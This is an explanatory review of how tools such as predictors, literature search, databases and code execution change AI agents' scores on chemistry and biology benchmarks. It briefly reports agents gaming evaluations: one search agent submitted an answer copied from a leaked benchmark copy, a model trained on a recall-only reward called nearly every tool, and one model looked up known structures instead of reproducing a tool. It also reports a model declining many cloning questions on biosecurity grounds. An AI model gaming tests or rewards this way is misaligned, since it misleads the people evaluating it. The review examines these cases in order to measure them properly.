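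Extra evidence can also lower a score. One question was whether a molecule was "classified as a hazardous substance with documented toxicity". ChemToolAgent's predictor gave a 7.85% chance that it was toxic. The agent then checked PubChem, where the molecule was identified as the drug paricalcitol and listed as fatal if swallowed, so it answered yes, but the answer key had "no". The agent's answer fits the question's wording better than the key's does, but the agent would have scored higher by trusting the predictor. On the benchmark's toxicity task, the Claude version of the agent scored 58%, against 90% for the specialised model.

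### The exam questions

Yu and colleagues also used chemistry questions from three existing benchmarks. The MMLU questions are at school and college level, and most of those used here have ten answer options. The SciBench questions are college-level calculations, and the GPQA questions come from the Diamond set described earlier. The scores are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Exam | Questions | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools | Claude alone | Claude with tools |
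|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU chemistry | 70 | 80.5 | 71.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| SciBench chemistry | 223 | 60.7 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 |
| GPQA chemistry | 93 | 40.5 | 33.8 | 52.3 | 45.9 |

The tools lowered five of the six scores. Claude gained on SciBench, where it often used Python for the arithmetic.

GPT-4o's losses on MMLU and GPQA each amount to only six or seven questions. If the two conditions were separate samples, the margin of error on either difference would be about 14 points, so neither loss is convincing by itself. A paired test would be more sensitive, but it needs the answers item by item. Yu and colleagues had also removed MMLU questions that every model got right in early trials, which saved money but makes the gap look wider than it would on the full exam. ChemCrow, which they ran with the same two models, scored below the model alone in all six comparisons, and that consistency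 is better evidence than any single figure.

### Why the exam scores fell

Of 64 errors that the GPT-4o agent made on MMLU, over 90% were reasoning errors. On one question, the agent had to work out what remains after a gram of rubidium reacts with a gram of bromine. It correctly calculated the amounts in Python and noted that there was more than enough bromine to react with all the rubidium, but then wrongly concluded that the bromine would run out first. On another question, it used no tools, ruled out option B in its reasoning, and then answered B.

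These examples do not show that the tools caused the errors. A model without tools can't make tool errors, so nearly all of its mistakes would be reasoning errors too. Yu and colleagues classified only the agent's mistakes, not those of GPT-4o alone.

They suggest two causes. One is cognitive load, because the model has to understand the question, choose tools and interpret their output at once, and may lose track of the main argument. The other is confusing tool output, which may be wrong or contradict the model's existing knowledge.

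By their own counts, at most six of the 64 errors were something other than reasoning errors. Over three runs, the agent gave about 20 more wrong answers than GPT-4o alone, so faulty tool output could explain less than a third of the loss. In one case of faulty output, a web search named silicon as the element with the lowest electron affinity among four options, when the answer was calcium. Correct output could still distract a model, and the resulting mistake would count as a reasoning error under their classification.

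Later work with exact tools is consistent with this. *From Proof to Program* (2025) compared models with and without a code interpreter, using GPT-5 to rate their errors. With the interpreter, models made fewer arithmetic and algebra errors, but nearly every model made more logic errors and unjustified assumptions. Wrong tool output is unlikely to have caused this increase, since an interpreter computes exactly what the code specifies.

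The evidence on cognitive load is mixed. When Yu and colleagues added five worked examples of tool use to the MMLU prompt, the GPT-4o agent rose from 71.0% to 75.7% and the Claude agent from 70.0% to 82.9%. Without tools but also given examples, the models scored 79.0% and 78.6%, so the loss from adding tools shrank for GPT-4o and became a gain for Claude. Yu and colleagues think the examples may have reduced the load. But examples also give the model more to read, and it seems at least as likely that they helped by showing the agents how to combine tool calls with ordinary reasoning. ChemToolAgent already had a tool that passed a question to the same model without tools, so the agent could have used the model's own ability.

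Instructions can matter as much as capacity. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, the test of unnecessary tools described earlier, adding one sentence about the tool's scope raised the answer rate by up to 45.6 points but also made models skip some calls they needed. If one sentence can recover that much, overload is not the main problem in that setting. For chemistry exams, the missing experiment is to run ChemToolAgent's loop and instructions with the tools switched off.

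### Training models to use the tools

If agents lose marks because the procedure is unfamiliar, training should help. *CheMatAgent* (2025) introduced ChemToolBench, which pairs each question with a reference list of tool calls. A typical question asks for a compound's PubChem number and then its molecular weight, which the agent can look up only with that number. *One Policy Is Enough* (Dariani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained small open models on these questions and tested them on 200 that need an average of 3.15 calls.

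The models were trained in two ways. In imitation, the model learns to reproduce the reference calls and a written answer. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own calls to the real tools and receives a reward for matching the reference. The table shows how well the models chose their tools and how often their final answers were right, both in percent.

| Training | Qwen-2.5-7B, tool choice | Qwen-2.5-7B, answers | Llama-3.1-8B, tool choice | Llama-3.1-8B, answers |
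|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 54.0 | 51.3 | 24.5 |
| Imitation | 93.5 | 65.5 | 94.8 | 69.5 |
| Reinforcement | 92.1 | 60.0 | 94.5 | 62.5 |
| Both | 95.8 | 68.5 | 95.9 | 64.0 |

The measure of tool choice here is the F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of the agent's calls that appear in the reference and recall *R* is the share of the reference calls that the agent made. When the reward counted only recall, the model learned to call nearly every tool, making 18.33 calls per question, and in 97% of runs it used up its calls without answering. Adding precision to the reward fixed this.

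Choosing the right tools did not guarantee a right answer. Reinforcement learning after imitation learning improved Llama's tool choice but lowered its answer score by 5.5 points, probably because the reward did not depend on the answer. Errors also accumulate over a chain of calls. The values Qwen's tools returned matched the reference 88.9% of the time. At 3.15 calls per question, if errors were independent, about 0.889<sup>3.15</sup>, or 69%, of the questions would be free of them, which is close to the 68.5% Qwen answered correctly.

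Longer chains of tool calls are hard for much larger models too. In *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 solved 98.9% of chemistry questions that needed two rounds of tool calls but 44.9% of those that needed six or seven. Running it inside ChemCrow changed its overall score on these questions by less than a point. A much smaller trained model, with 8 billion parameters, matched Opus on the longest chains.

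Neither study included a condition without tools, so neither can show how much the tools added to these scores or whether training would prevent the loss on exams.

### What newer models gain and lose

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Crucible*, compared models with and without 75 chemistry tools on 1,078 research tasks. All 14 open models they tested scored higher with tools, by 15 to 33 percentage points. The best, GLM-5.3, rose from 23.9% to 54.5%. Some of this gain is automatic, because 50 of the tasks require the agent to test reaction conditions and give no credit for untested ones. For GLM-5.3, those tasks account for only about 1.5 of the 30.6 points.

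ChemToolAgent's reaction tools nearly erased the difference between two models, but these tools widened the differences between models. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was 11 points without tools and 24 with them. The agents had to do more here than copy a string into a predictor, and they often made bad decisions. One agent considered whether an additive might disable the catalyst in a reaction, dismissed the idea as speculative and predicted a yield of 80%, but the measured yield was 0.5%. Another ranked a structure first after a tool had shown that the structure's formula was wrong. In 90 of 98 attempts at tasks whose requirements no molecule could meet, agents submitted a molecule anyway.

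The best retrosynthesis score was 31%, but this understates the agents' ability. An answer is marked correct only if one of up to ten suggested routes matches the route in the original patent, so other workable routes count as wrong.

Models may eventually need some of these tools less. The blogger cwagen notes that Claude can already predict NMR shifts, which chemists use to identify structures, about as accurately as two widely used programs. cwagen would still give Claude a dedicated predictor because it costs far less to run, and adds that a record of tool calls lets chemists check how an agent reached its result. A tool could therefore be useful even if its tool gain were zero.

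No one has published a rerun of ChemToolAgent's exam comparison with models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether the loss persists in chemistry. The closest test, *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026), uses school mathematics. It sorted questions into easy and hard by whether a model usually got them right without tools. For six models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, tools lowered the average score on easy questions from 93.2% to 86.4% and raised it on hard ones from 16.4% to 46.0%. Both changes are somewhat exaggerated, because sorting by the no-tool score puts lucky answers in the easy group and unlucky ones in the hard group.

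As models improve, tools help less on exams because more of the questions become easy for the models, as most of GPQA Diamond already is. However, the newer models that Han and colleagues tested on experimental data all did slightly better with tools overall. A loss as large as GPT-4o's now seems unlikely for the leading models, but with tools they may still get a few questions wrong that they would have got right alone.

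## Literature search

Most chemistry tools compute an answer, whereas a literature tool only finds existing text. Many research questions are answered in a single paper, so without a search even a very knowledgeable model can do little more than guess.

### PaperQA2 step by step

PaperQA2, which the research organisation FutureHouse built in 2024, shows how such a tool works. It is an agent with four tools of its own. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, describe roughly this sequence:

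1. The agent turns the question into keywords. A search tool finds candidate papers and cuts their text into passages.
2. An evidence tool converts the question and the passages into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, and keeps the 30 passages closest to the question.
3. A language model reads each of these passages, summarises what it says about the question and scores its relevance.
4. If the evidence looks thin, the agent searches again with other keywords, or calls a tool that follows citations to and from the relevant papers.
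5. A language model writes a cited answer from the best summaries.

The agent's best runs averaged only 1.26 searches per question, but accuracy fell significantly when Skarlinski and colleagues made the tools run once in a fixed order, with no chance to go back. Removing the summaries in step 3 also lowered accuracy. But when a weak model such as GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the summaries, PaperQA2 did worse than when it passed on the raw passages.

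The test for this system was LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions about obscure findings in recent papers. Each answer appears in the body of a paper but not in its abstract, and ideally nowhere else in the literature. Test-takers can also choose "insufficient information". Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, and precision is the share of attempted questions answered correctly, so accuracy equals precision times the share attempted. Nine people who had, or were working towards, a PhD in biology or a related field answered subsets of the questions. They had about a week and could use any online tools, and their pay depended on their results.

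| | Precision | Accuracy | Attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperQA2 | 85.2% | 66.0% | 78% |
| Human experts | 73.8% | 67.7% | about 92% |

PaperQA2 and the experts answered about the same share of questions correctly. The claim of superhuman performance on this test is based on PaperQA2's higher precision, which it achieved while declining more questions. A scientist may well prefer that, but it is not the same as finding more answers.

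LitQA2 is part of FutureHouse's *LAB-Bench*, a set of biology tests from the same year. FutureHouse first ran the tests on models without tools and reported that the models did far worse than humans on nearly all of them, but noted that many LitQA2 questions need tools. Anyone who read only those scores would have badly underestimated what a 2024 model could do with a search system.

People and AI systems can misreport a source even when they have access to it. Skarlinski and colleagues also used PaperQA2 to write Wikipedia-style articles about genes. Experts graded 375 statements from these articles and the matching Wikipedia articles, without knowing which statements came from which. The cited sources did not support 13.5% of PaperQA2's statements and 24.9% of Wikipedia's.

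PaperQA2 could read only text. In *Introducing PaperQA3*, White, Braza and colleagues (2026) describe a successor that also reads figures and tables, checks for retractions and lets the model control when the search stops. They report accuracy gains of 15% to 45% over PaperQA2.

Other models can also use PaperQA2 as a tool. For Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), testers gave 199 LitQA2 questions to four open models, first without tools and then with PaperQA2 and at most five tool calls. Search raised the scores sharply, and LitQA2 was the only LAB-Bench test in the report on which any model scored at least as high as human experts. But Meta had loaded PaperQA2 with every paper that LitQA2 asks about, so the models were searching a library certain to contain the answer, which is much easier than searching millions of papers. The report also warns that good tools may hide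 differences between models, as the reaction predictors did in ChemToolAgent.

### LABBench2's literature questions

LABBench2, the successor to LAB-Bench, has more than 1,900 tasks. About two thirds concern literature, and the rest cover databases, DNA sequences, cloning and laboratory protocols. Contracted biologists wrote most of the literature tasks as open-response questions whose answers appear in only one source.

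The table shows the best score on each of four search tasks, all achieved by GPT-5.2 Pro. Edison Scientific's *Benchmarks* page lists its last update as March 2026, so newer models are missing.

| Task | Questions | Where the answer is | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LitQA3 | 168 | Full text of a paper | 85.1% |
| PatentQA | 121 | A patent | 90.9% |
| TrialQA | 120 | A clinical trial record | 93.3% |
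| SuppQA2 | 125 | A paper's supplementary files | 36.8% |

These scores almost certainly come from runs with web search. Laurent and colleagues found that search raised scores substantially on papers, patents and trials. It also helped with supplementary files, but scores there stayed far lower. They suspect this is because supplements can be PDFs, spreadsheets, images or raw data.

GPT-5.2's average score across the benchmark rose from 34.5% without tools to 60.9% with web search and code execution, the largest increase among five models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the smallest increase, from 32.5% to 47.1%. These differences overstate the effect of the tools, because the runs with tools also used a higher reasoning setting. GPT-5.2's average with tools also leaves out one of the 15 parts that its no-tool average includes.

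The LitQA3 result, at least, seems repeatable. In June 2026, GPT-5.2 with tools scored 79.9% on another version of the benchmark, which the UK AI Security Institute lists in its collection of tests. This is close to the 81.5% that Laurent and colleagues had reported.

### Finding a source and reading it

A wrong answer to a search question could mean that the agent never found the paper or that it misread it. LABBench2 separates these by asking each of its figure and table questions in three ways. In the first, the agent gets the image of the figure or table. In the second, it gets the whole paper and has to locate the right figure. In the third, it gets only the question and has to find the paper too. The best scores were:

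| | Image given | Paper given | Nothing given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | 66.3% | 64.4% | 42.6% |
| Tables | 95.0% | 88.0% | 70.0% |

GPT-5.2 had the best figure score in all three versions, so its results show how the best score fell from one version to the next. It missed a third of the questions when given the figure, two more out of 101 when it had to locate the figure in the paper, and another 22 when it also had to find the paper. The difference of two questions is well within chance. If GPT-5.2 reads the papers it finds as well as the papers it is given, the share *f* of papers it found satisfies 0.644*f* = 0.426, so *f* is about 66%.

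But GPT-5.2 got 81.5% on LitQA3, which also requires finding the right paper. So it probably found more than 66% of the papers in the figure test but often failed to get the figure itself. Search tools return mostly text, and an agent can reach the right article without seeing its images. Similarly, with PHREEQC, an agent could compute the right value without opening the report that contained it. White and colleagues attribute much of PaperQA3's improvement to being able to retrieve and view images and tables. They work for Edison Scientific, as do most of the people who wrote LABBench2, so their comparisons with rival systems are not independent.

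On table questions, unlike figure questions, most of the loss in score comes from having to find the table, because models already read tables almost perfectly. Better image reading would therefore raise scores a lot on the figure questions but hardly at all on the table questions. The differences between versions are rougher for tables, because a different model had the top score on each version.

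### When the search finds the answer key

Developers publish many benchmarks online with their answers, and an agent with web search may find them. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) logged the sources that three Perplexity search agents retrieved while answering benchmark questions. One benchmark was Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult questions by experts in many fields. For about 3.4% of these questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, then saw a different one in the copy and submitted that instead.

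To check whether the questions with leaks were just easier, Han, Mankikar and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. Averaged over the whole test, the drop is 0.034 × 15, or about half a point. This is small compared with the gain from search as a whole, which roughly tripled one agent's HLE score, but it could still change the ranking of two closely matched systems.

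Answers also appear on sites other than Hugging Face. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined everything that Tongyi Deep Research, an open search agent, retrieved on six medical tests. The study used a language model to detect pages that gave away the answer. A hand check on one test showed that the model found 83% of the real leaks and raised no false alarms.

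| Test | Questions | Answer leaked | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| HLE, medical | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.4% | 40.6% |

MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and exam-preparation sites have copied its questions widely. The agent got about 95% of the leaked questions right and about 85% of the others. Excluding the leaked questions lowers its score from 87.3% to about 84.7%. If the two groups are equally difficult, leaks account for two or three of the 15 points that search added.

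Wang and colleagues put the inflation at up to 4% for HLE, which looks too high. That figure seems to come from comparing the agent's overall score, 24.8%, with its 20.8% on questions where the search results included no site associated with benchmarks. Merely seeing such a site did not reliably help on the other tests. The detector found leaked answers for only three HLE questions, which can add at most 2 points to the score.

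Leaks can also be common without changing the score much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without.

Restricting an agent to scholarly sources does not reliably prevent leaks. Valyu Deep Research, which appears to search curated collections such as PubMed, had no leaks on those 100 MedQA questions. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from the abstracts of PubMed papers, its leak rate was 78%. Whether such leaks spoil a test depends on the test's purpose. PubMedQA asks the model to work out a study's conclusion from its results, which is unnecessary if a page states the conclusion, whereas LitQA3 asks the model to find the page that states the answer.

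Published conclusions also cause this problem in tests of evidence synthesis. Princeton University's *SciConBench* has more than 9,000 questions for which experts have already written conclusions. The agent has to reach its own conclusion from evidence on the web. It could copy the experts' text if it found it, so the harness blocks pages that contain that text. With the block in place, agents score low on a measure of how many of their factual statements are correct and how many of the experts' statements they include.

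### Blocked sites, date limits and fixed collections

Blocking a website is the easiest remedy, but testers have to know which sites to block. Wang and colleagues found answers on question banks, forums and homework sites as well as dataset hosts, and new copies can appear at any time. A broad block also removes useful material. GitHub, for example, hosts benchmark answers alongside much scientific code and data.

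Date limits are meant to exclude copies and commentary that appear after a test's release. Han, Mankikar and colleagues limited the Perplexity agents to pages published before each benchmark's release. Scores on HLE fell but stayed well above those without search. The limit may have lowered scores by removing leaks, legitimate sources, or both. The filter also relied on dates in each page's metadata and could miss pages without them. Even a perfect date filter would let through exam questions that were online before the benchmark, and it would hide later corrections and retractions.

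A fixed collection of papers gives every agent the same material and, unlike the web, does not change between runs. But someone has to assemble the collection and include every paper needed to answer the questions. A small collection makes the search unrealistically easy, as in Meta's test.

A fixed library also lets researchers remove every document that supports an answer, which is impossible on the open web. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) did this for questions from BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts. Six models had four attempts at each question. Without tools, they answered an average of 26.1% of the questions correctly in at least one attempt. With a search tool that could no longer find the evidence, the average was 6.2%. *LiveBrowseComp* attributes the drop to agents abandoning correct answers because the search returned misleading documents. Some of the drop could also come from agents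 declining to give answers they could not confirm, which would be good conduct in a research assistant.

The remaining option is to write new questions. *LiveBrowseComp* has 335, each depending on a fact that was less than 90 days old when the benchmark was built. Three people tried to solve each question by web search, and the developers discarded it if anyone succeeded within 30 minutes. Other checkers looked for older sources that gave the same answer. This takes a lot of paid work, and the questions lose their value once models train on newer text.

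Publishing the agent's searches and the pages it opened lets others look for leaks, whatever remedy testers choose. Many commercial systems make this hard because they return only a report and a list of links.

### What a closed-book score says when lookup is available

A no-tool score on questions like those in LitQA3 is a very poor measure of scientific knowledge, because the question writers deliberately chose facts that hardly anyone would remember. White and colleagues include no-tool scores only to show how well models can do without sources.

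On GPQA, by contrast, the Perplexity agents scored about the same with search, without search, with Hugging Face blocked and with a date limit. The model either has the knowledge and reasoning that these questions need or gains little from looking things up, so its score without tools is a good estimate of its score with search.

BrowseComp lies between the two. Using only knowledge from training, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4%. Search added 28.5 points for MiniMax M2.5 and 49.4 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which narrowed the gap between them from 24 points to about 3.

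What a model knows still affects how it searches. *LiveBrowseComp* found that more than half of the agents' queries started from the model's own guesses rather than from anything it had retrieved. This helps when a guess is right, because the agent then only has to confirm it. Every model scored below 2% on the new questions without tools. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although both took people about the same effort. Models' rankings on BrowseComp also no longer reliably predicted their rankings on the new questions. A high closed-book score is therefore weak evidence that a model can find results published after its training ended, which is a major reason researchers search the literature.

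## Biological databases and sequence tools

Biologists keep much of their data outside their papers. A laboratory that sequences a gene or solves a protein's structure usually deposits the result in a public database, and the paper may give only the record's number. An agent that reads papers well may still be unable to answer questions about that data.

### Why a database query is harder than a web search

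A biologist may want to know where the human gene for p53, a protein that suppresses tumours, lies on its chromosome. A web search works with almost any wording, because many pages describe this gene and the search engine ranks them by how well they match. A database query, however, has to use the right identifier. The gene's official symbol is TP53, but its record is number 7157 at the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) and ENSG00000141510 in Ensembl, a European genome database. The mouse version is Trp53, and TP53BP1 is a different human gene, whose protein binds to p53. A query for either returns a valid record for the wrong gene.

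Once it has the right record, the agent still has to choose the right field and filters. Biologists number the positions on a chromosome according to a reference genome, and two versions of the human reference genome are in wide use. The gene TP53 lies nearly 97,000 positions further along in the newer version than in the older one. Each number is correct for its own version, so an agent that mixes up the versions gets no error message. An agent can also miscount matches, because NCBI's search service lists only the first 20 unless the request asks for more. If there are more than 20 and the agent counts the list instead of reading the total, it will report 20.

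Errors at these steps compound. If an agent has to pick the database, find the identifier, choose the field, set the filters and read off the value, and gets each step right 85% of the time, it will answer about 44% of questions correctly (0.85<sup>5</sup>).

### DbQA2

DbQA2, the database part of LABBench2, has 86 questions about 43 data sources. To choose the sources, Laurent and colleagues used a language model to identify where researchers had obtained or deposited the data for 1,000 recent biology preprints on bioRxiv. They kept the most common sources and added others that experts suggested. Biologists then wrote questions about obscure details in each source, so that a model could not answer from memory.

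Gemini 3 Pro has the best score on Laurent and colleagues' leaderboard, with 39 of the 86 questions correct (45.3%). The best score on the patent questions, which also require finding one particular document, is twice as high. Only a few parts of LABBench2 have lower best scores, including the questions on supplementary files and those on figures that the agent must find itself. For all three kinds of question, a text search often does not return the material that contains the answer.

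With only two questions per source on average, DbQA2 cannot show which databases an agent handles well.

### Exact operations on DNA

Tools help much more when the agent already has the data and only has to process it exactly. SeqQA2 tests this with 20 questions for each of 20 types of task on DNA and protein sequences, such as designing primers or calculating GC content. CloningQA has 14 longer problems. In cloning, a biologist inserts a piece of DNA into a carrier, often a small ring of DNA that bacteria will copy. For each problem, the agent designs the whole procedure, including the DNA pieces, the enzymes and the order of steps. It writes the plan in a simple fixed format, and a program simulates the steps to check that they produce the right DNA.

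Tools raised scores substantially on both tests, probably through code execution, and narrowed the gap between the models' scores. Laurent and colleagues call tool use a "great equalizer" on these tasks. A model that can run code does not have to copy and transform long strings reliably by itself. IBM's reaction predictor similarly removed the difference between two models in ChemToolAgent.

Code helps more with some tasks than others. On SeqQA2 questions with the sequence in the prompt, tools helped especially with GC content and enzyme calculations. Every model did worst on tasks that involve finding or changing a particular stretch within a longer sequence, such as primer design, where the agent has to decide which stretch it needs before it can write the code. A good average score can therefore hide a weakness in a skill biologists need every day.

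### When the agent has to fetch the sequence

Many of these tasks come in the three forms described earlier, with the sequence pasted into the question, supplied as a file, or left for the agent to fetch. On SeqQA2, models did slightly better with pasted sequences than with files. On CloningQA, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did better with files when they had tools, probably because many of the sequences are 3,000 bases or longer, which makes retyping errors likely. GPT-5.2 Pro did badly with files because its programming interface did not accept the right file types.

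All models scored very poorly when agents had to fetch the sequence, even with tools. The agent first has to solve a database problem like those in DbQA2, and a nearly correct sequence is no use because the checking program works on exact letters.

The harness may be part of the cause. The code-execution services that developers offered with these models typically had no internet access. An agent could process a sequence in code but could not use code to download it, and its search tool could find the database's web page but could not save the sequence as a file. A biologist with an ordinary computer could download the sequence and process it on the same machine.

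Which model ranks first also depends on how testers combine the three forms. On SeqQA2, Edison Scientific's leaderboard has Gemini 3 Pro first with 52.5%, while Laurent and colleagues' leaderboard, with the same number of runs, has Claude Opus 4.6 first with 44.2%. Laurent and colleagues rank models by mean score, which probably includes the weak retrieval runs, while Edison seems to use each model's best result. The two leaderboards agree on DbQA2, which has only one form.

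Refusals also lower some scores. In the rerun of Laurent and colleagues' benchmark that the UK AI Security Institute lists, GPT-5.2 declined about 40% of the cloning questions on biosecurity grounds, so its low score there partly reflects its developer's safety policy and is weak evidence of whether it could have designed the DNA.

### Biomni's curated toolkit

One remedy is to prepare the databases and programs before the agent needs them. The best-known attempt is Biomni, a biomedical agent from Stanford University. The Biomni paper appeared in *Science* in July 2026. More than 10,000 laboratories use a prototype, according to Stanford's *Meet Biomni* (2026).

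The preprint *Biomni* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team chose the agent's tools. They used a language model to list the tasks, software and databases required by the research in 2,500 bioRxiv papers, 100 from each of 25 fields. They then removed duplicates and anything a model could do with a few lines of code. Scientists and coding agents built 150 specialised tools, each of which had to pass a test case. Biomni also includes 105 software packages and 59 databases.

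Each large online database has a single function that accepts a question in plain language. A language model inside the function reads a description of the database's structure and writes the query, so the agent does not have to learn each database's layout. The team downloaded other databases and stored them as tables. For each job, a language model picks the relevant resources, and the agent writes code to combine them.

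Biomni scored 74.4% on a sample of DbQA, the multiple-choice predecessor of DbQA2, compared with 74.7% for human experts and 40.8% for a general coding agent. On SeqQA, Biomni scored 81.9% and the experts 78.8%. This comparison is fairer than the one FutureHouse made when it introduced the tests, because FutureHouse let the humans use any tools and gave the models none.

The 33.6-point lead over the coding agent probably overstates what a toolkit adds in general. Huang and colleagues used 45 questions from the same benchmark to refine Biomni's tools and database functions, then tested it on 315 new questions of the same kinds. On 52 biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, for which they had not tuned it, Biomni scored 17.3% and the coding agent 12.8%, a difference of two or three questions. Those questions may also depend less on databases.

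Huang and colleagues also built eight tests from research tasks, such as diagnosing a rare disease or finding the gene behind a trait. Biomni scored on average 43% higher than the coding agent in relative terms. This average depends heavily on two tasks, where Biomni led by 180% and 79%, while on the other six it led by 4% to 19%. The reported average lead of 402% over the model without tools is even less informative, because about three quarters of it comes from one task on which Biomni scored 21 times as high.

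Part of Biomni's advantage also comes from planning in code. Huang and colleagues tested a version that instead chained its actions in the style of *ReAct*. On two of the eight tasks, Biomni beat this version by more than it beat the coding agent, so this version must have scored below the coding agent on those tasks.

In a cloning test, a senior researcher graded complete protocols without knowing who had written them, and rated Biomni's about as accurate and complete as those of an experienced postdoctoral scientist. A scientist then followed one of Biomni's protocols in the laboratory and sequenced two bacterial colonies, both of which contained the intended DNA.

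An agent with good tools can still miss an absurd result. One researcher gave Biomni 458 files of wearable sensor data and asked about body temperature after meals. Biomni reported an average rise of 2.19°C, and a rise of 15.56°C in one person. Core temperature cannot rise that far after a meal. The sensors measured skin temperature, which clothing or a warm room could easily have affected, but Huang and colleagues present the result as a finding about metabolism.

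### Galaxy against custom code

Galaxy is a web platform that supplies computing power and thousands of analysis programs, which biologists run by filling in forms. In *Putting AI agents to the test with Galaxy*, Qiu, Lyra and Goecks (2026) gave agents 160 analysis tasks and had them either use Galaxy or write their own code. Three OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and two versions of GPT-5.6) and DeepSeek V4 Pro each did every task three times each way in the same harness, for 3,840 runs in total.

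| Benchmark | Tasks | With Galaxy | With custom code |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkflowBench | 10 | 98.2% | 94.6% |
| BixBench-Verified-50 | 50 | 87.7% | 87.2% |
| CompBioBench | 100 | 87.0% | 86.7% |

The gap on CompBioBench is about four of the 1,200 runs in each condition. Its margin of error would be nearly 3 points even if all the runs were independent. The largest gap is on WorkflowBench, but that test has only ten tasks. Qiu and colleagues, who write for the Galaxy project, also built it from Galaxy's own collection of workflows.

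The two conditions were also more alike than their names suggest. In roughly 30% to 40% of the tasks, the agents found Galaxy's tools insufficient and wrote small tools inside the platform. Agents writing custom code could presumably install many of the same open-source programs that Galaxy offers. So the study mostly compares two ways of reaching similar software, and it doesn't measure how well the agents would do without specialist software.

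### What equal accuracy implies

A current model seems able to do much of the packaging itself for this kind of analysis. *Agentic systems are adept at solving well-scoped, verifiable problems in computational biology* supports this with results from CompBioBench, the benchmark it introduced. General coding agents started with an almost bare computer, fetched whatever data and tools they needed, and scored between 78% and 83%. These results also suggest that the poor retrieval scores on LABBench2 are not a fixed limit, although the tasks differ.

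Biomni's large lead on DbQA suggests the opposite, but that comparison was with 2025 agents on questions about databases, where a ready-made query function saves the most work. Rerunning it with a 2026 model would show whether the advantage came from the databases or from the weaker models of the time. A fixed toolkit also needs constant additions, and one assembled by hand is hard to adapt and expand. For this reason, *STELLA* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a biomedical agent that improves its own capabilities as it works.

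Agents with equal average scores may still differ on harder problems. On CompBioBench's hardest questions, the coding agents' scores ranged from 49% to 69%, a much wider spread than on the whole test. Qiu and colleagues also counted only final answers, and an agent can reach the right answer by a poor method. *BiomniBench* grades the steps of 100 data-analysis tasks, and its scores differed more between harnesses than between successive generations of models. However, Phylo introduced this benchmark, and its *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) reports that the company's own agent, Biomni Lab, did best on it.

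In *ReproBAIT* (2026), coding agents read the papers describing specialised biological AI tools and tried to train their own versions. Claude Opus 5 matched the published performance of one tool and exceeded that of ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences. Scores fell sharply on the most complex tool, RFD3. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the drop only by looking up known structures instead of reproducing the tool. The public code for ProteinMPNN and RFD3 may have been in the models' training data, which would have made those tools easier to reproduce. The two tools that Claude reproduced also need little computing power to train by current standards, and larger ones would need far more. An agent that can write the software for a tool may therefore still need outside computers, or data it cannot access from its own machine.

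A platform can also be worth using for the record it leaves. Qiu and colleagues found that Galaxy's interface helps scientists see what an agent did, check its results and redirect it. A script can also provide a record if the agent saves it with the data and software versions, but a biologist who does not program may find it much harder to check.

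## Analysing research data by writing code

An agent that has found the right dataset still has to analyse it. Scientists mostly do this by writing short programs in languages such as Python or R, and some benchmarks test whether agents can do the same. The agent gets data files, a research goal and a computer with common scientific packages. It writes and runs code until it has the requested result, such as a number or a set of tables. A fixed-rule grader usually compares this result with one the testers already have.

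A no-tool score would mean little here. A model that can read a million tokens at once can take in about four megabytes of ordinary text, while the raw data behind one biology paper can exceed 100 gigabytes. Without code the model could only guess, so nearly all of its score with tools would be tool gain. It is more useful to compare small datasets with large ones, and tasks that specify the analysis with tasks that let the agent choose it.

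### From single analyses to whole studies

DiscoveryBench and ScienceAgentBench, both from 2024, are early examples. In DiscoveryBench, an agent is given data and a question and must identify the relationship the data support. ScienceAgentBench has 102 tasks from 44 published papers, and in each task the agent writes a program for one part of a paper's analysis. BixBench followed in 2025 with short analyses of biological data. CompBioBench, from 2026, has 100 separate problems in computational biology, which took models 11 to 18 minutes each on average.

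Agents have since become good at tasks of this length. In the Galaxy comparison described in the previous section, they scored about 87% on both CompBioBench and a set of 50 BixBench tasks.

Some of these tasks may be easier than they look, because an agent can get the answer from a single tool output. In *AutoSciBench*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had agents write new tasks modelled on CompBioBench and revise any that proved easy or had a shortcut in test runs. Accuracy on the new tasks was 22.4 points lower on average. Some of that drop is automatic, since the system kept revising tasks that agents could solve. But Kim and colleagues also point out that a broken program usually prints an error message, whereas a flawed data analysis can fail without one, as a flawed PHREEQC input file can. The agent then has to go back to the raw data to discover the problem.

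### BixBench3

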